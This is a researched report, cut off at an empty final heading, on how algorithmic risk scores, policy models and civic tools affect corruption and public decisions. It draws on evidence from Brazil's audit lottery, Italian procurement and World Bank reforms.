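# AI in public administration, policy simulation and civic decision tools: the evidence on corruption and democratic decisions

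## Corruption, public decisions and the three kinds of tool

Public authorities use algorithms to choose which taxpayers to audit, screen tenders for signs of collusion, forecast what a reform will cost and sort proposals from residents. Some of these tools apply rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases, and many governments have recently added language models, which read and write text. Advocates expect such tools to reduce corruption and improve public decisions. Sceptics expect officials to accept the tools' output without question, so that nobody is held responsible for bad decisions. Researchers in economics, political science and computer science have tested both views, but their findings are hard to compare, partly because studies cited as evidence on corruption have often measured something else.

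### What counts as corruption

Transparency International, a campaign organisation, defines corruption in its guide *What is corruption?* as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. The British government uses a similar definition, which *International approaches to recording corruption and monitoring intervention outcomes* (Shipley, Dávid-Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out and compares with practice in 15 other countries. The British definition adds that the abuse "usually" breaches a law, a regulation or a standard of integrity, which leaves room for legal corruption, such as drafting a law to favour a particular firm. The gain need not be money, and it can go to a friend or a party.

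Officials entrusted with power generally have discretion, the freedom to decide a case by their own judgment. A health inspector uses it to decide whether a kitchen is clean enough, and an evaluator uses it to score a bid. Sensible administration depends on discretion, but bribers pay officials to use it in their favor.

Corruption is hard to count using definitions this broad. The *Statistical framework to measure corruption* (2023), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), rejects any single definition for measurement and instead uses a list of offences: bribery, embezzlement, money laundering, illicit enrichment and abuse of functions.

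Waste in public spending is easily mistaken for corruption. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) used a policy experiment around a national procurement agency to compare what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. Some bodies paid systematically more than others for equivalent goods. The paper divided the excess into active waste, which benefits the official who decides (through a bribe, for instance), and passive waste, which does not (as when red tape raises the price). Passive waste made up 83 percent of the estimated total. A tool that brought every buyer down to the lowest price would have saved Italy a good deal of money, mostly by removing incompetence and red tape rather than corruption. The estimate covers only standardised goods, and the mix could be different for a bridge or a software contract.

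Fraud and tax evasion are distinct from corruption. The OECD chapter *Fraud prevention* (2026) describes fraud as deception for material gain at someone else's expense, which may or may not involve an abuse of public office. A shopkeeper who hides income from the tax office has no entrusted power to abuse, but an inspector who takes money to overlook that income does. Error is unintentional, as when a claimant misreads a form or a clerk types the wrong figure.

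Official totals often combine different kinds of loss, such as fraud, error, mismanagement and corruption. Britain's National Audit Office put the cost of fraud and error to taxpayers at £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook* (2026) repeats an estimate that 8 to 25 percent of global public investment may go to "mismanagement and corruption". Neither figure is an estimate of corruption alone, so a tool that reduced either total might not have reduced bribery.

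### Tools that administer, simulate and aggregate

Administrative algorithms handle individual cases. They score taxpayers, screen tenders, value property for taxation and sometimes decide claims outright. In 2025, Albania even named an AI system a minister. The OECD's *Integrity in public procurement* (2026) describes a more ordinary example, South Korea's Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System. It uses data such as the bid price, the number of bidders and the procurement method to calculate a risk score, which ranks tenders by how likely they are to involve a violation. Officials are expected to collect more information on tenders that score above a set threshold, but the score alone does not establish a violation.

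Policy models simulate how a proposed decision would affect a whole population. With microsimulation, a finance ministry considering an increase in child benefit can apply the proposed rules to each household in a sample and add up the cost. Other models simulate interactions among many artificial actors, or prompt a language model to answer as citizens of different backgrounds would. Simulating corruption itself is still mostly a plan. The OECD's *AI in fighting corruption and promoting public integrity* places models of officials and firms, which a government could use to test an anti-corruption law before passing it, "further down the line".

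Civic aggregation tools collect many people's views and combine them into a map, a summary, a ranking or a joint statement. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, gives the example of Taiwan, where organisers used the program Polis to chart where participants agreed and disagreed on questions such as how to regulate ride-hailing apps.

These tools differ in how directly they bear on corruption. A tender-screening program is used at the point where an official could take a bribe. A benefit model or an opinion map mainly concerns whether a decision is well informed and reflects what people want. Any effect on corruption is indirect. For instance, published forecasts might make it harder to pass off a favour to one industry as a public benefit.

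### How widely governments use them

In the survey for the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. Routine uses were the most common, with 31 countries using AI in internal processes and 27 in public services. Only 13 used it to support policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 two years earlier, and 12 used it for oversight and accountability. The answers cover 2023 and 2024 and do not include the United States or Germany, so present use is probably wider. The survey also counts countries rather than systems, so a country with one pilot can count as much as one with hundreds of programs.

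Anti-corruption work itself is further behind. Of 40 countries that answered a 2024 OECD survey on procurement, 3 used AI to look for integrity risks in public purchasing, while 16 used data analytics of some kind. By contrast, 29 of the 38 OECD members reported using AI in tax administration, mainly to detect evasion and fraud. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that governments use AI to check taxpayers much more often than to check their own purchasing. Among 59 anti-corruption agencies, audit institutions and similar bodies that the OECD surveyed in 2024, 30 were exploring possible uses of generative AI but did not use it. Two years later, the OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which drew on consultations with 15 audit institutions, still found adoption at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and daily operation.

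These surveys have no comparable count for policy models and civic tools. The nearest substitute is the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which collects 200 government uses of AI. Civic participation is among the largest groups in the collection, and policy evaluation is among the smallest. But the collection is a poor guide to how common each use is, because it also has relatively few cases from tax administration, where three quarters of member countries report using AI. Governments have also begun using language models less formally in policy work. In the OECD survey, 15 of 36 countries used generative AI to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to help write policy documents.

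### How researchers measure corruption

Every measure of corruption in use is partial, because some offences never reach the authorities. Both parties to a bribe usually want it kept quiet, often no single victim is in a position to complain, and witnesses may fear retaliation. UNODC judges that the "dark figure", the criminologists' term for these unreported offences, is arguably larger for corruption than for most crimes.

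Audit findings come from inspectors who examine the accounts of a ministry, town or project. They are detailed and reveal corruption that citizens don't see. But audits record irregularities, which include missing signatures as well as stolen road budgets, and a kickback agreed in private may leave the paperwork in order. Expenditure tracking, a related method, follows money from the treasury to the school or clinic it was meant for and records how much arrives. It shows where money goes missing, but not whether anyone took it or who did.

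Price comparisons are useful because prices exist whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. But a high price may reflect red tape or poor bargaining rather than corruption, as the Italian purchases show. A corrupt contract can also carry a normal price if the supplier recovers the bribe by pouring thinner concrete.

Court cases meet the highest standard of proof and are the most common official data on corruption. Their number depends on the work of police and prosecutors at least as much as on the amount of corruption, so a rise in convictions can mean more bribery or better enforcement. UNODC recommends reading them alongside surveys of people's experience of bribery. A high rate of reported bribes with few convictions suggests a weak response by the state.

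Surveys of experience are much more useful than surveys of perception. Surveys of experience ask people who dealt with an official in the past year whether they paid a bribe or were asked for one. Italy's statistical office asked about 40,000 people these questions in 2015–16. Such surveys are the nearest thing to a direct measure of petty bribery, and they can capture some of the bribery missing from official records. They don't work for defence contracts or financial regulation, where the public has nothing to report. Memory and interpretation also distort the answers; for example, a firm that lost a tender may blame favouritism. Surveys of perception ask how corrupt people think the country is. Shipley and colleagues point out that the answers shift with scandals, media coverage and party loyalty, and UNODC considers these surveys unsuitable for tracking levels or trends.

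Red flags are features of a tender or payment that are associated with corruption but do not prove it. A Hungarian program screens European tender notices for 40 risk indicators, including very short deadlines and a low number of bids. Researchers most readily use single bidding as a flag because nearly every procurement database records it. A lone bid can mean that the buyer wrote the specification to favor a friend, that only one firm in the region repairs lifts, or that the buyer advertised badly. The OECD therefore treats a flag as a reason to look into the cause. Similarly, a research model that predicts single bidding very well does not necessarily predict corruption.

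### Ground truth and selective labels

To judge a risk score, a researcher has to compare it with the best available independent record of what happened, which computer scientists call the ground truth. The term is too strong in this field, because the record is always one of the measures just described, usually audit findings or convictions, and has the same gaps.

One especially damaging gap is that records show violations only in the cases somebody chose to inspect, a problem known as selective labels. In a hypothetical ministry, officials took bribes on 50 of 500 road contracts and 50 of 500 school-meal contracts. The auditors distrust road builders, so they inspect 200 road contracts and 10 meal contracts, picked at random within each group. On average, they will find 20 corrupt road contracts and 1 corrupt meal contract. If an analyst then treats every contract without a finding as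 clean, the corruption rate will appear to be 4 percent for road contracts and 0.2 percent for meal contracts. A model trained on this data will rate road contracts as twenty times riskier, even though the true rate is 10 percent for both.

The usual accuracy test does not expose the mistake because the test cases come from the same records. If the ministry follows the scores, it sends next year's auditors to the road contracts, and their findings seem to confirm the model. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025) describes this outcome for models trained only on detected cases. They become good at finding similar cases, and the kinds of corruption that already go undetected become even more likely to be missed.

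Dropping the uninspected contracts would fix the invented example, because 20 in 200 and 1 in 10 are both 10 percent. This wouldn't work for most real records, because auditors act on tips, rumours and experience that no database contains, so the contracts they inspect differ from apparently similar ones they don't. An audit office can avoid this problem by choosing cases at random, as Brazil did when it selected municipalities for audit by lottery. But random audits are expensive and most of them find little, which is why audit offices want risk scores.

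### From a prediction to less corruption

An accurate risk score can reduce corruption only if somebody acts on it. An official has to open the file, the office needs staff to follow it up, and the law has to let them stop a payment or send the case to prosecutors. The intervention must then prevent corruption that would otherwise have happened, rather than move it into contracts that the model rates as safe. Suppose a program flags 100 tenders, 80 of which are rigged. Officials have time to check ten and cancel eight, but the same firms win the repeat tenders through a subsidiary. Corruption has not fallen, even though the predictions were accurate and officials acted on some of them.

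A study can establish one of these results without touching the others, and its design largely determines which.

| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which a tool would reduce corruption | Whether those conditions hold anywhere |
| Test on past records | Prediction | Whether an office would act on the score, and to what effect |
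| Experiment on officials | Action: whether people follow, ignore or over-trust the advice | Behaviour in real files with real consequences |
| Field experiment, which assigns real cases or places at random to different procedures | Action, and also the effect on violations if researchers measure them independently | Other places and longer periods |
| Observation of a system in use | Action: alerts, audits, cancelled tenders | What would have happened without the system |
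| Comparison of a simulation with real outcomes or real people | Prediction, for policy models and simulated citizens | Whether anyone decided better because of it |

Independent measures of corruption matter because a detection tool changes the audit records that researchers would otherwise use. If better targeting leads auditors to more violations, recorded corruption rises, possibly while actual corruption falls. A researcher with only the audit office's files cannot tell whether corruption rose or detection improved. Prices, surveys of people's experience of corruption, or a separate set of random audits can help.

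The sequence is similar for policy models and civic tools, but the last step is different. The forecast or summary has to be accurate, decision-makers have to use it, and their decision has to be better than the one they would have made otherwise. Judging whether a decision is better is harder than counting bribes, because people disagree about what a better decision is.

Governments seldom follow the sequence to its end. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey reported measuring any impact of their AI systems, and the recorded benefits are often gains in speed. A Korean program, for example, cut the time for preparing tender documents by 70 percent. Anti-corruption policy in general has the same weakness. In research from 2022, Shipley and colleagues found that countries mostly checked whether they had carried out the measures they had promised, and found no country that had completed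 a detailed evaluation of its national strategy.

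## Why an algorithm might reduce corruption, and how corruption can adapt

Economists usually explain bribery as a calculation. An official takes a bribe (b) when it is worth more than the sanction (S) multiplied by the chance of detection (p), or b > p × S. A government can deter bribery by raising p or S, and algorithms might help mainly by raising p.

Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, review the evidence for this idea and set out a fuller version, based on work by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. In this version, an official who is caught loses a job with wage w and earns v elsewhere. Taking the bribe also carries a personal burden d, such as guilt. A corrupt official ends up with v if the auditors find out and with w + b − d if they don't, so the official gains from corruption when (1 − p)(b − d) > p(w − v). Where a public job pays little more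 than the alternatives, w − v is small and even frequent detection deters few people. The model also implies that a corrupt service attracts people with a low d, who gain most from working there. A level of auditing that keeps one civil service honest may therefore be too low for another.

Officials seem to respond to p. In Buenos Aires, the prices that public hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of a crackdown on corruption. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on village roads in Indonesia. Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent in randomly chosen villages, and hired engineers to estimate what each road should have cost. Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points, or about 30 percent. It did not fall to zero, even though every village in the audited group knew the auditors were coming. An audit adds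 to p only if it produces proof. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly faults such as improper receipts, which would not support a prosecution.

### Klitgaard's formula and the two routes

Robert Klitgaard, a scholar of public policy, expressed a similar idea as a formula that anti-corruption agencies still quote: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability (C = M + D − A). Klitgaard (1998) explains in *International Cooperation Against Corruption* that corruption tends to appear where someone controls a good or service, decides who gets it and does not have to answer for the decision.

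Nobody can put numbers into the formula, and a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, calls it "affirmatively misleading". Monopoly is probably its weakest term. Olken and Pande describe Indonesian districts whose forestry officials sold permission to log illegally. As the number of districts grew, the officials competed, wood became cheaper and more forest disappeared, so breaking up the monopoly increased the harm. The formula is still convenient for seeing what an algorithm could change, which is mostly discretion and accountability.

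An algorithm can reduce officials' discretion. If a program calculates a benefit from fixed rules, a clerk has less power to change the amount in return for a bribe. Online procurement similarly limits an official's power to keep unwanted bidders away. When Indian states introduced it for road projects, the roads got better, apparently because better contractors won the bids, but the roads did not get cheaper.

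The other route is to increase accountability by making detection more likely. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, argue that AI can search records too large for human auditors and has no personal interest in the outcome. They see most promise in places where the police and prosecutors are themselves corrupt. They also suggest that officials cannot tamper with a process that has no human in it, but this claim is too strong, because even a fully automatic process depends on people to supply its data, choose its rules and impose the sanction.

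### An example with 50 audits

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 officials, each with the chance to take a bribe of 10,000. The sanction is 100,000, so the bribe stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 10 percent. The ministry can afford 50 audits a year, and we generously assume that an audit always catches a corrupt official. If the ministry audits at random, each official has a 5 percent chance of being audited. The expected sanction is then 5,000, half the value of the bribe, so the audits deter nobody.

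Now the ministry buys a program that calculates risk scores and uses all 50 audits on the 250 officials with the highest scores. These officials face a 20 percent chance of detection and an expected sanction of 20,000, so they stop taking bribes. The other 750 face no audits and keep taking them. Corruption falls by a quarter if all officials had equal opportunities for corruption, or by 70 percent if the flagged officials handled 70 percent of the corrupt deals.

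Some of this gain doesn't depend on prediction. The ministry could also deter 250 officials by picking them at random and telling them so. It could even deter 500 this way, since spreading the 50 audits over them would give each a 10 percent chance of being audited, which is just enough. The score improves the choice of whom to deter. The flagged officials also have to know, or at least suspect, that they are flagged. Otherwise each of them expects the average chance of 5 percent, and taking the bribe pays again.

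Officials who learn how the score works can also evade it. Suppose the score depends heavily on single bidding, and a favoured firm can get a friend to submit a losing bid for 2,000. An official who arranges this drops out of the flagged quarter and keeps 8,000 with no risk. Under random audits the same bribe was worth only 5,000 on average, after allowing for the sanction, so a corrupt official would prefer the algorithm. The program would still flag 250 people, because a ranking always has a top quarter, but more of them would be honest or careless. The auditors would find less corruption, and the ministry might well conclude that it had fallen.

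Gaming the flags costs money, however, and if staying out of the flagged quarter cost more than 10,000, the bribe would no longer be worth taking. A designer should therefore prefer red flags that are expensive to avoid, such as a price far above the market rate, over ones that a friendly second bidder can remove.

### Where corruption goes

Corrupt officials can also manipulate other steps in the process without tampering with the score. In procurement, an official can write a specification so narrow that only one firm meets it, split a contract so that each part falls below the threshold for tighter controls, or declare an emergency. These tactics can work even if an algorithm ranks bids perfectly, because it ranks only the bids it receives.

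Whoever enters the data has a similar opportunity, even when the formula leaves no room for judgment. Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading benefits for votes. Olken and Pande report an estimate from an earlier version of the study that three million people, about 40 percent of the beneficiaries, had their scores changed.

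The people who buy and run a system also have power over it, and its purchase is a public contract. Prosecutors in Albania have investigated the country's digital agency. A firm that maintains a risk score could leave out a client, and a database administrator could delete a flag. Such changes may affect thousands of cases at once, whereas inspectors who take bribes usually corrupt only the cases they handle.

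Closer checks can also push honest officials away from open competition. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied public purchasing in Chile, where the comptroller was more likely to audit public bodies that scored above certain cutoffs, and compared bodies just above the cutoffs with those just below. After an audit, public bodies used fewer auctions and bought more by direct contract, often citing an emergency, and more of their contracts went to firms that had supplied them before. Officials moved away from auctions because auctions had more steps in which they could make a mistake. The auditors' checklist had 53 possible checks for auctions and between 4 and 7 for direct contracts. Chile has relatively little corruption, and this shift did not depend on any official being corrupt. A model trained on such audit findings could learn that open auctions are riskier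 than direct contracts, and steer officials further away from them.

### The World Bank's change of rules

The fullest test of displacement in procurement examines a reform rather than an algorithm. In November 2003 the World Bank changed its rules for purchases it finances. Buyers had to advertise tenders electronically, make more use of online procurement and publish procurement plans they could be held to. The Bank also had to review any decision to reject all bids. The new rules applied only to projects approved after the change, so for years buyers in the same countries awarded contracts under both sets of rules. David-Barrett and Fazekas (2020), in *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, used this overlap to compare contracts under the old and new rules, matching those of similar value, in the same sectors and years, from countries and buyers with similar past risk.

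| Share of matched contracts | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single bidder, all procedures | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Single bidder, competitive procedures | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Single bidder, non-competitive procedures | 67.3% | 81.0% |
| Awarded by a non-competitive procedure | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Supplier won more than one contract in 1998–2014 | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| Signed within 14 days of the award | 25.0% | 29.4% |
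| Foreign supplier | 15.8% | 13.7% |

The reform almost halved single bidding in competitive procedures and raised the average number of bidders. But buyers began to use non-competitive procedures more, which the reform had left largely unchanged, and those procedures attracted even fewer bids than before. David-Barrett and Fazekas interpret this as corrupt buyers moving to the remaining loopholes, and conclude that the reform may have had no net benefit.

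I'd

 treat "nil" as the pessimistic end of the range. The fall in single bidding from 22.4 to 18.7 percent already includes the non-competitive contracts, so on that measure displacement offset only part of the gain. The rise within non-competitive procedures rests on 168 matched pairs, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 23 percentage points. It may also have an innocent explanation, if buyers moved purchases there that only one firm could supply. The figure for fast signing is harder still to interpret. The study treats a quick signature as a warning sign, while a summary of the same research project by GI-ACE, the anti-corruption research programme that supported it, lists a slow one. On the other side, the study has no data on how firms carried out the contracts, and some corruption could have moved there unseen.

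Other studies also find partial displacement. The Indonesian audits reduced missing spending, but project leaders and village officials hired more of their relatives. In India, a scheme that tied nurses' pay to attendance worked for about six months, until the local health administration began excusing many more absences. A short pilot of an algorithm could miss this kind of adaptation.

David-Barrett and Fazekas recommend that reformers monitor the whole procurement process and, at the same time, tighten controls on the alternatives to open tenders. A tender-screening program would therefore score direct contracts and later contract changes as well as open tenders.

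### Who controls the tool

A government that can search officials' bank records for bribes can also search them for material on its opponents. Klitgaard warned long before these tools existed that anti-corruption campaigns are often used against the opposition, and advised governments to prosecute offenders from the ruling party first. Köbis and colleagues extend this concern to AI, arguing that tools run by governments tend to concentrate power, while tools run by citizens, campaign groups or journalists can shift it towards the public. Their main example of government use is China's "Zero Trust" project, which cross-referenced 150 protected databases, including bank statements and property transfers, to estimate which officials were likely to be corrupt. Their examples of citizen use include Rosie, a Brazilian program that posts on Twitter about suspicious expense claims by members of Congress.

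The argument combines a claim about power with a hope of reducing corruption. The reasoning about power is persuasive, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect: research on how people behave once they have power, and warnings about countries with weak courts. On corruption, there are experiments, and government monitoring has worked better in them than monitoring by residents. When Olken tested monitoring by residents in the Indonesian villages, inviting hundreds of them to meetings about the road reduced the theft of wages but not of materials. Workers have a strong reason to complain about lost wages, while a thinner road harms each resident only slightly. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schoolchildren took them home, because neighbourhood leaders gave the forms to their own supporters.

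Software could remove some of these obstacles. Villagers in Indonesia noticed inflated prices much more easily than missing gravel, and a program that compared deliveries with plans might help them. But the program would need the delivery records, which the government holds. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* (2021), Köbis, Starke and Rahwan point out that citizens can use internal government data only if someone publishes or leaks it. Participation also tends to fade. The website of a Nigerian project that let truckers report bribes at checkpoints had disappeared by the time Köbis, Starke and Rahwan wrote their later article.

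Some of the strongest results come from combining the two approaches. Brazil's federal government published the findings of its lottery audits. When the findings came out before an election, mayors with two recorded violations were 7 percentage points less likely to be re-elected than mayors with none, and 11 points less likely where a local radio station could broadcast the news. The auditors had the access needed to find violations, and voters could impose a sanction that the mayor did not control. So who else can see a tool's results matters more, and who runs it matters less, than Köbis and colleagues suggest.

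### Secret rules, changing rules and random audits

Keeping the rules secret can make them harder to game. In Colombia, the break at the threshold appeared only when officials had the formula. But secrecy also creates problems. An official or firm that the program wrongly flags cannot contest a rule it cannot see, and Köbis and colleagues note that even a false accusation of corruption can do lasting damage to a reputation. Outsiders cannot check whether the program flags the government's rivals more often than its friends. The few people who know the rule can sell it. And as in the example of the 50 audits, officials who cannot tell that they are at risk have less reason to stop. A ministry can preserve some deterrence by publishing which kinds of conduct it looks for and how often it audits, while keeping the exact weights secret. It can also let a court or an independent auditor inspect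 the full model.

Changing the rules makes old ways of cheating less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. In 2016, Colombia revised its poverty score to include a prediction of each household's capacity to earn, and began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases. The checks presumably made false answers harder to give, but they also involved a much wider search of poor people's personal data, which Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, describes as experimenting with their information.

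Random audits are the most useful addition, because officials cannot manipulate a random draw. Suppose the ministry in the example chooses 25 of its 50 audits at random from the whole staff and 25 from the flagged quarter. Flagged officials then face about a 12 percent chance of being audited, which is still enough to deter them. Everyone else faces a 2.5 percent chance, which would deter them only if the sanction reached 400,000. The random audits also test the score, because about 19 of the 25 would fall on officials whom the program rates as safe. If those officials had learned to avoid its flags, the auditors would find their bribes.

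## Predicting corruption from past budgets and tenders

Researchers can test a risk score on old records before any government uses it. They take cases that auditors or police have already examined and use most of them to train a model, which searches for patterns that separate the cases with a violation from the rest. The model then scores the cases left out of training, and the researchers compare those scores with what the auditors or police found.

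Researchers need to hold some cases back for testing because a flexible model can memorise the ones it was trained on. Given hundreds of details about each contract, it can usually find a combination that fits every corrupt one, including coincidences that will never recur. Many researchers therefore divide the records into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been used once for testing.

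### Brazil's audit lottery

Some of the best records for predicting corruption come from Brazil, because municipalities there were chosen for audit at random. The federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began selecting them by public lottery in 2003, leaving out cities with more than 500,000 people. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors typically spent a couple of weeks in each municipality, checking a random selection of the federal transfers it had received over the previous three or four years. The CGU published their reports, and by 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

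The lottery largely avoids the problem of selective labels, although the auditors looked only at federal money and could still miss a well-hidden kickback.

The audits reduced corruption. The economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns at their first audit with towns that CGU had audited before. Because the lottery had picked both groups, the difference between them measures the effect of the earlier audit. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, reports 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited towns. Mismanagement, such as misfiled documents, did not change. Using a model, the economists attribute nearly three quarters of the reduction to officials' fear of legal consequences. The effect was concentrated in towns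 with their own judicial district, so better targeting of audits might achieve little in places without working courts.

### Reading corruption from a budget

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) used towns' budgets to predict what auditors would find. They estimate that if a model chose which towns to audit, the same number of audits could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery did. The more detailed figures here come from the 2021 working paper, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*.

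The model's inputs were 797 budget items, from property taxes to transport spending. The researchers took their ground truth from the aud results of the first 29 lotteries, which covered 1,481 municipalities. They counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors found a severe irregularity such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing. By this definition, 42 percent of municipalities were corrupt at their first audit. A broader definition that included irregularities that might be mismanagement would have covered 76 percent.

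The models used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a town's property tax revenue exceeds a certain amount, and makes a prediction at the end of each path. A single tree's predictions are crude, so boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The models had about 70 trees each, with some 12,000 branching points in total.

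A common measure of such a model is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen corrupt town a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The boosted trees reached 0.777, while ordinary linear regression scored 0.487 on the same budgets.

However, the AUC of 0.777 comes from an easy version of the test. One audit covers several years of a town's budgets, and Ash and colleagues at first held out individual years. The model could therefore be trained on a town's 2005 budget and tested on its 2006 budget, with both labeled by the same audit. In an online appendix, they also held out whole municipalities, and the AUC fell to 0.631. A ministry that wants to score towns it has never audited should expect an AUC closer to 0.631.

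The result also depends on who codes the audit reports. When the researchers used another team's coding, which covered a somewhat different set of audits, the AUC rose to 0.90. But the two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.51, so a town could rank high on one and much lower on the other.

The model's predictions are also hard to explain. The budget items it used most were spending on agriculture and the town's share of a tax on rural land. A rise in either one increased the predicted risk in some towns and lowered it in others, so neither works as a warning sign. An auditor sent to a town with a high score would know that the budget looked suspicious overall, but not which invoices to check.

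### Replacing the lottery

Ash and colleagues then simulated a new audit policy. In an average year, CGU audited about 203 municipalities and found corruption in 95 of them, or 47 percent. In the simulation, auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest scores would have found corruption in roughly 170, or 86 percent. CGU could also have found 95 corrupt municipalities with only 111 audits.

These gains are probably optimistic. An earlier version of the study, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyzing Corruption in Local Public Finances* (2020), reported a 126 percent increase in detections, compared with about 80 percent in the 2021 version. Ash and colleagues report almost the same gain when they hold out whole municipalities, which is surprising because the model then ranks them much less accurately. This is possible, since the policy uses only the top 4 percent of the ranking while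 the AUC covers all of it, but a model that orders only 63 pairs in 100 correctly would have to be unusually accurate within that top 4 percent.

Brazil chose to audit towns by lottery partly because a lottery treats every party alike. Targeting by score alone would have sent more auditors to towns run by two right-leaning parties, the PTB and DEM, and fewer to towns run by the PMDB. The researchers therefore also simulated ranking towns separately within each party and auditing the same share of each party's towns. The detection rate fell only from 86 to 84 percent.

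All of this assumes that mayors keep budgeting as they did under the lottery. They could instead rearrange their accounts to avoid auditors, and a mayor who realised the town had a low score might steal more. Ash and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound on long-term deterrence. They recommend keeping some random audits, whose results would also help retrain the model.

The study also concedes that a lottery is a weak baseline. Experienced auditors choosing towns by judgment would probably do better than a lottery too, and nobody has compared them with the model in Brazil. CGU began choosing some municipalities by a risk score in 2016, after the study period. The simulation involved no auditors, so it could not show whether they would follow the ranking or how they would use it.

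Even if the simulated detection rate held up, the effect on corruption could be modest. A corrupt town's chance of an audit in a given year would rise from 3.6 to 6.7 percent. If every audit of a corrupt town succeeded, the sanction would still have to be about 15 times the gain to deter an official who considered only that year. Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimate that an audit leads to 8 percent fewer corrupt acts in a town. If all towns were equally corrupt, 203 audits would therefore reduce the national total by about 0.3 percent, and targeting might double that. The true figure would be higher, because the effects of audits can accumulate over the years and spread to neighbouring towns.

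### When corruption is rare

Brazil's figures would not apply where corruption is less common. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 contracts are corrupt, and a screen correctly classifies 90 percent of the corrupt contracts and 90 percent of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

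Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are correct, or about 15 in every 100. The screen wrongly flags just a tenth of the clean contracts, but there are so many clean contracts that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. If 47 percent of the contracts were corrupt, as in the Brazilian audits, 89 of every 100 flags from the same screen would be correct.

A yield of 15 in 100 could still be very useful to an audit office, since contracts chosen at random would yield 2. But it would be a bad basis for punishment, because if the office suspended payment on every flagged contract, 85 of every 100 suspensions would affect clean contracts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time.

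### Which red flags predict trouble in Italy

Scoring a contract for corruption risk before anyone signs it would be more useful than scoring a town years later, but reliable labels are harder to find. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) covers almost 13,000 Italian roadwork contracts from 2009 to 2015. It counts a contract as risky if the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption or a related crime. Fifteen percent of contracts met this definition, though firms with convictions had won only about 2 percent.

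Among the flags that Italy's anti-corruption authority could already monitor, the best predictor was whether officials scored bids on quality as well as price. Risky firms won more often when officials did so. In a smaller set of tenders, for which the researchers had the full documents, the risk was higher when qualitative criteria carried more weight. This is plausible because a corrupt evaluator has more freedom in judging a design than in comparing two prices. But the association was weak, and the European Union has since made scoring on several criteria the default, so the use of this method can't single out corrupt buyers if most buyers use it.

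Other popular flags were poor predictors. Buyers who invoked urgency, which lets them use faster procedures, were slightly less likely to hire a risky firm, but urgency was invoked in only about 2 percent of contracts, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The flag may carry no information, or corrupt officials may avoid the flags they know the authority is watching, as Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest. Cost overruns and delays, which some researchers use as signs of corruption, had almost no correlation with police investigations.

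The researchers also looked for tricks that the authority did not monitor, drawing partly on court judgments. In a case near Naples, firms had to visit the worksite before bidding. The official who handled the visits told the Casalesi, a Camorra clan, which firms were interested, and the clan could then persuade them not to bid. A database that records only prices and deadlines would show an ordinary tender with few bidders.

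Together, the flags predicted poorly in the simpler models. About a quarter of the contracts they marked as risky had gone to an investigated firm, compared with 15 percent of all contracts. A random forest, which combines the votes of many separately grown decision trees, appeared to do far better. With the full set of flags, it produced no false alarms among some 3,200 contracts. That result is suspiciously good for such a messy problem, and Decarolis and Giorgiantonio note that random forests tend to fit very well on the data used to build them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on next year's tenders.

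The problem of selective labels also applies to the police records. The police typically opened an investigation after a rival firm made allegations. If all the firms in a province shared out the contracts among themselves, no rival would complain, and the model would be trained to classify their tenders as clean. Each label also covers a whole firm, so an investigation into one deal marks every contract the firm won, including the honest ones.

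### Contracts without a verdict

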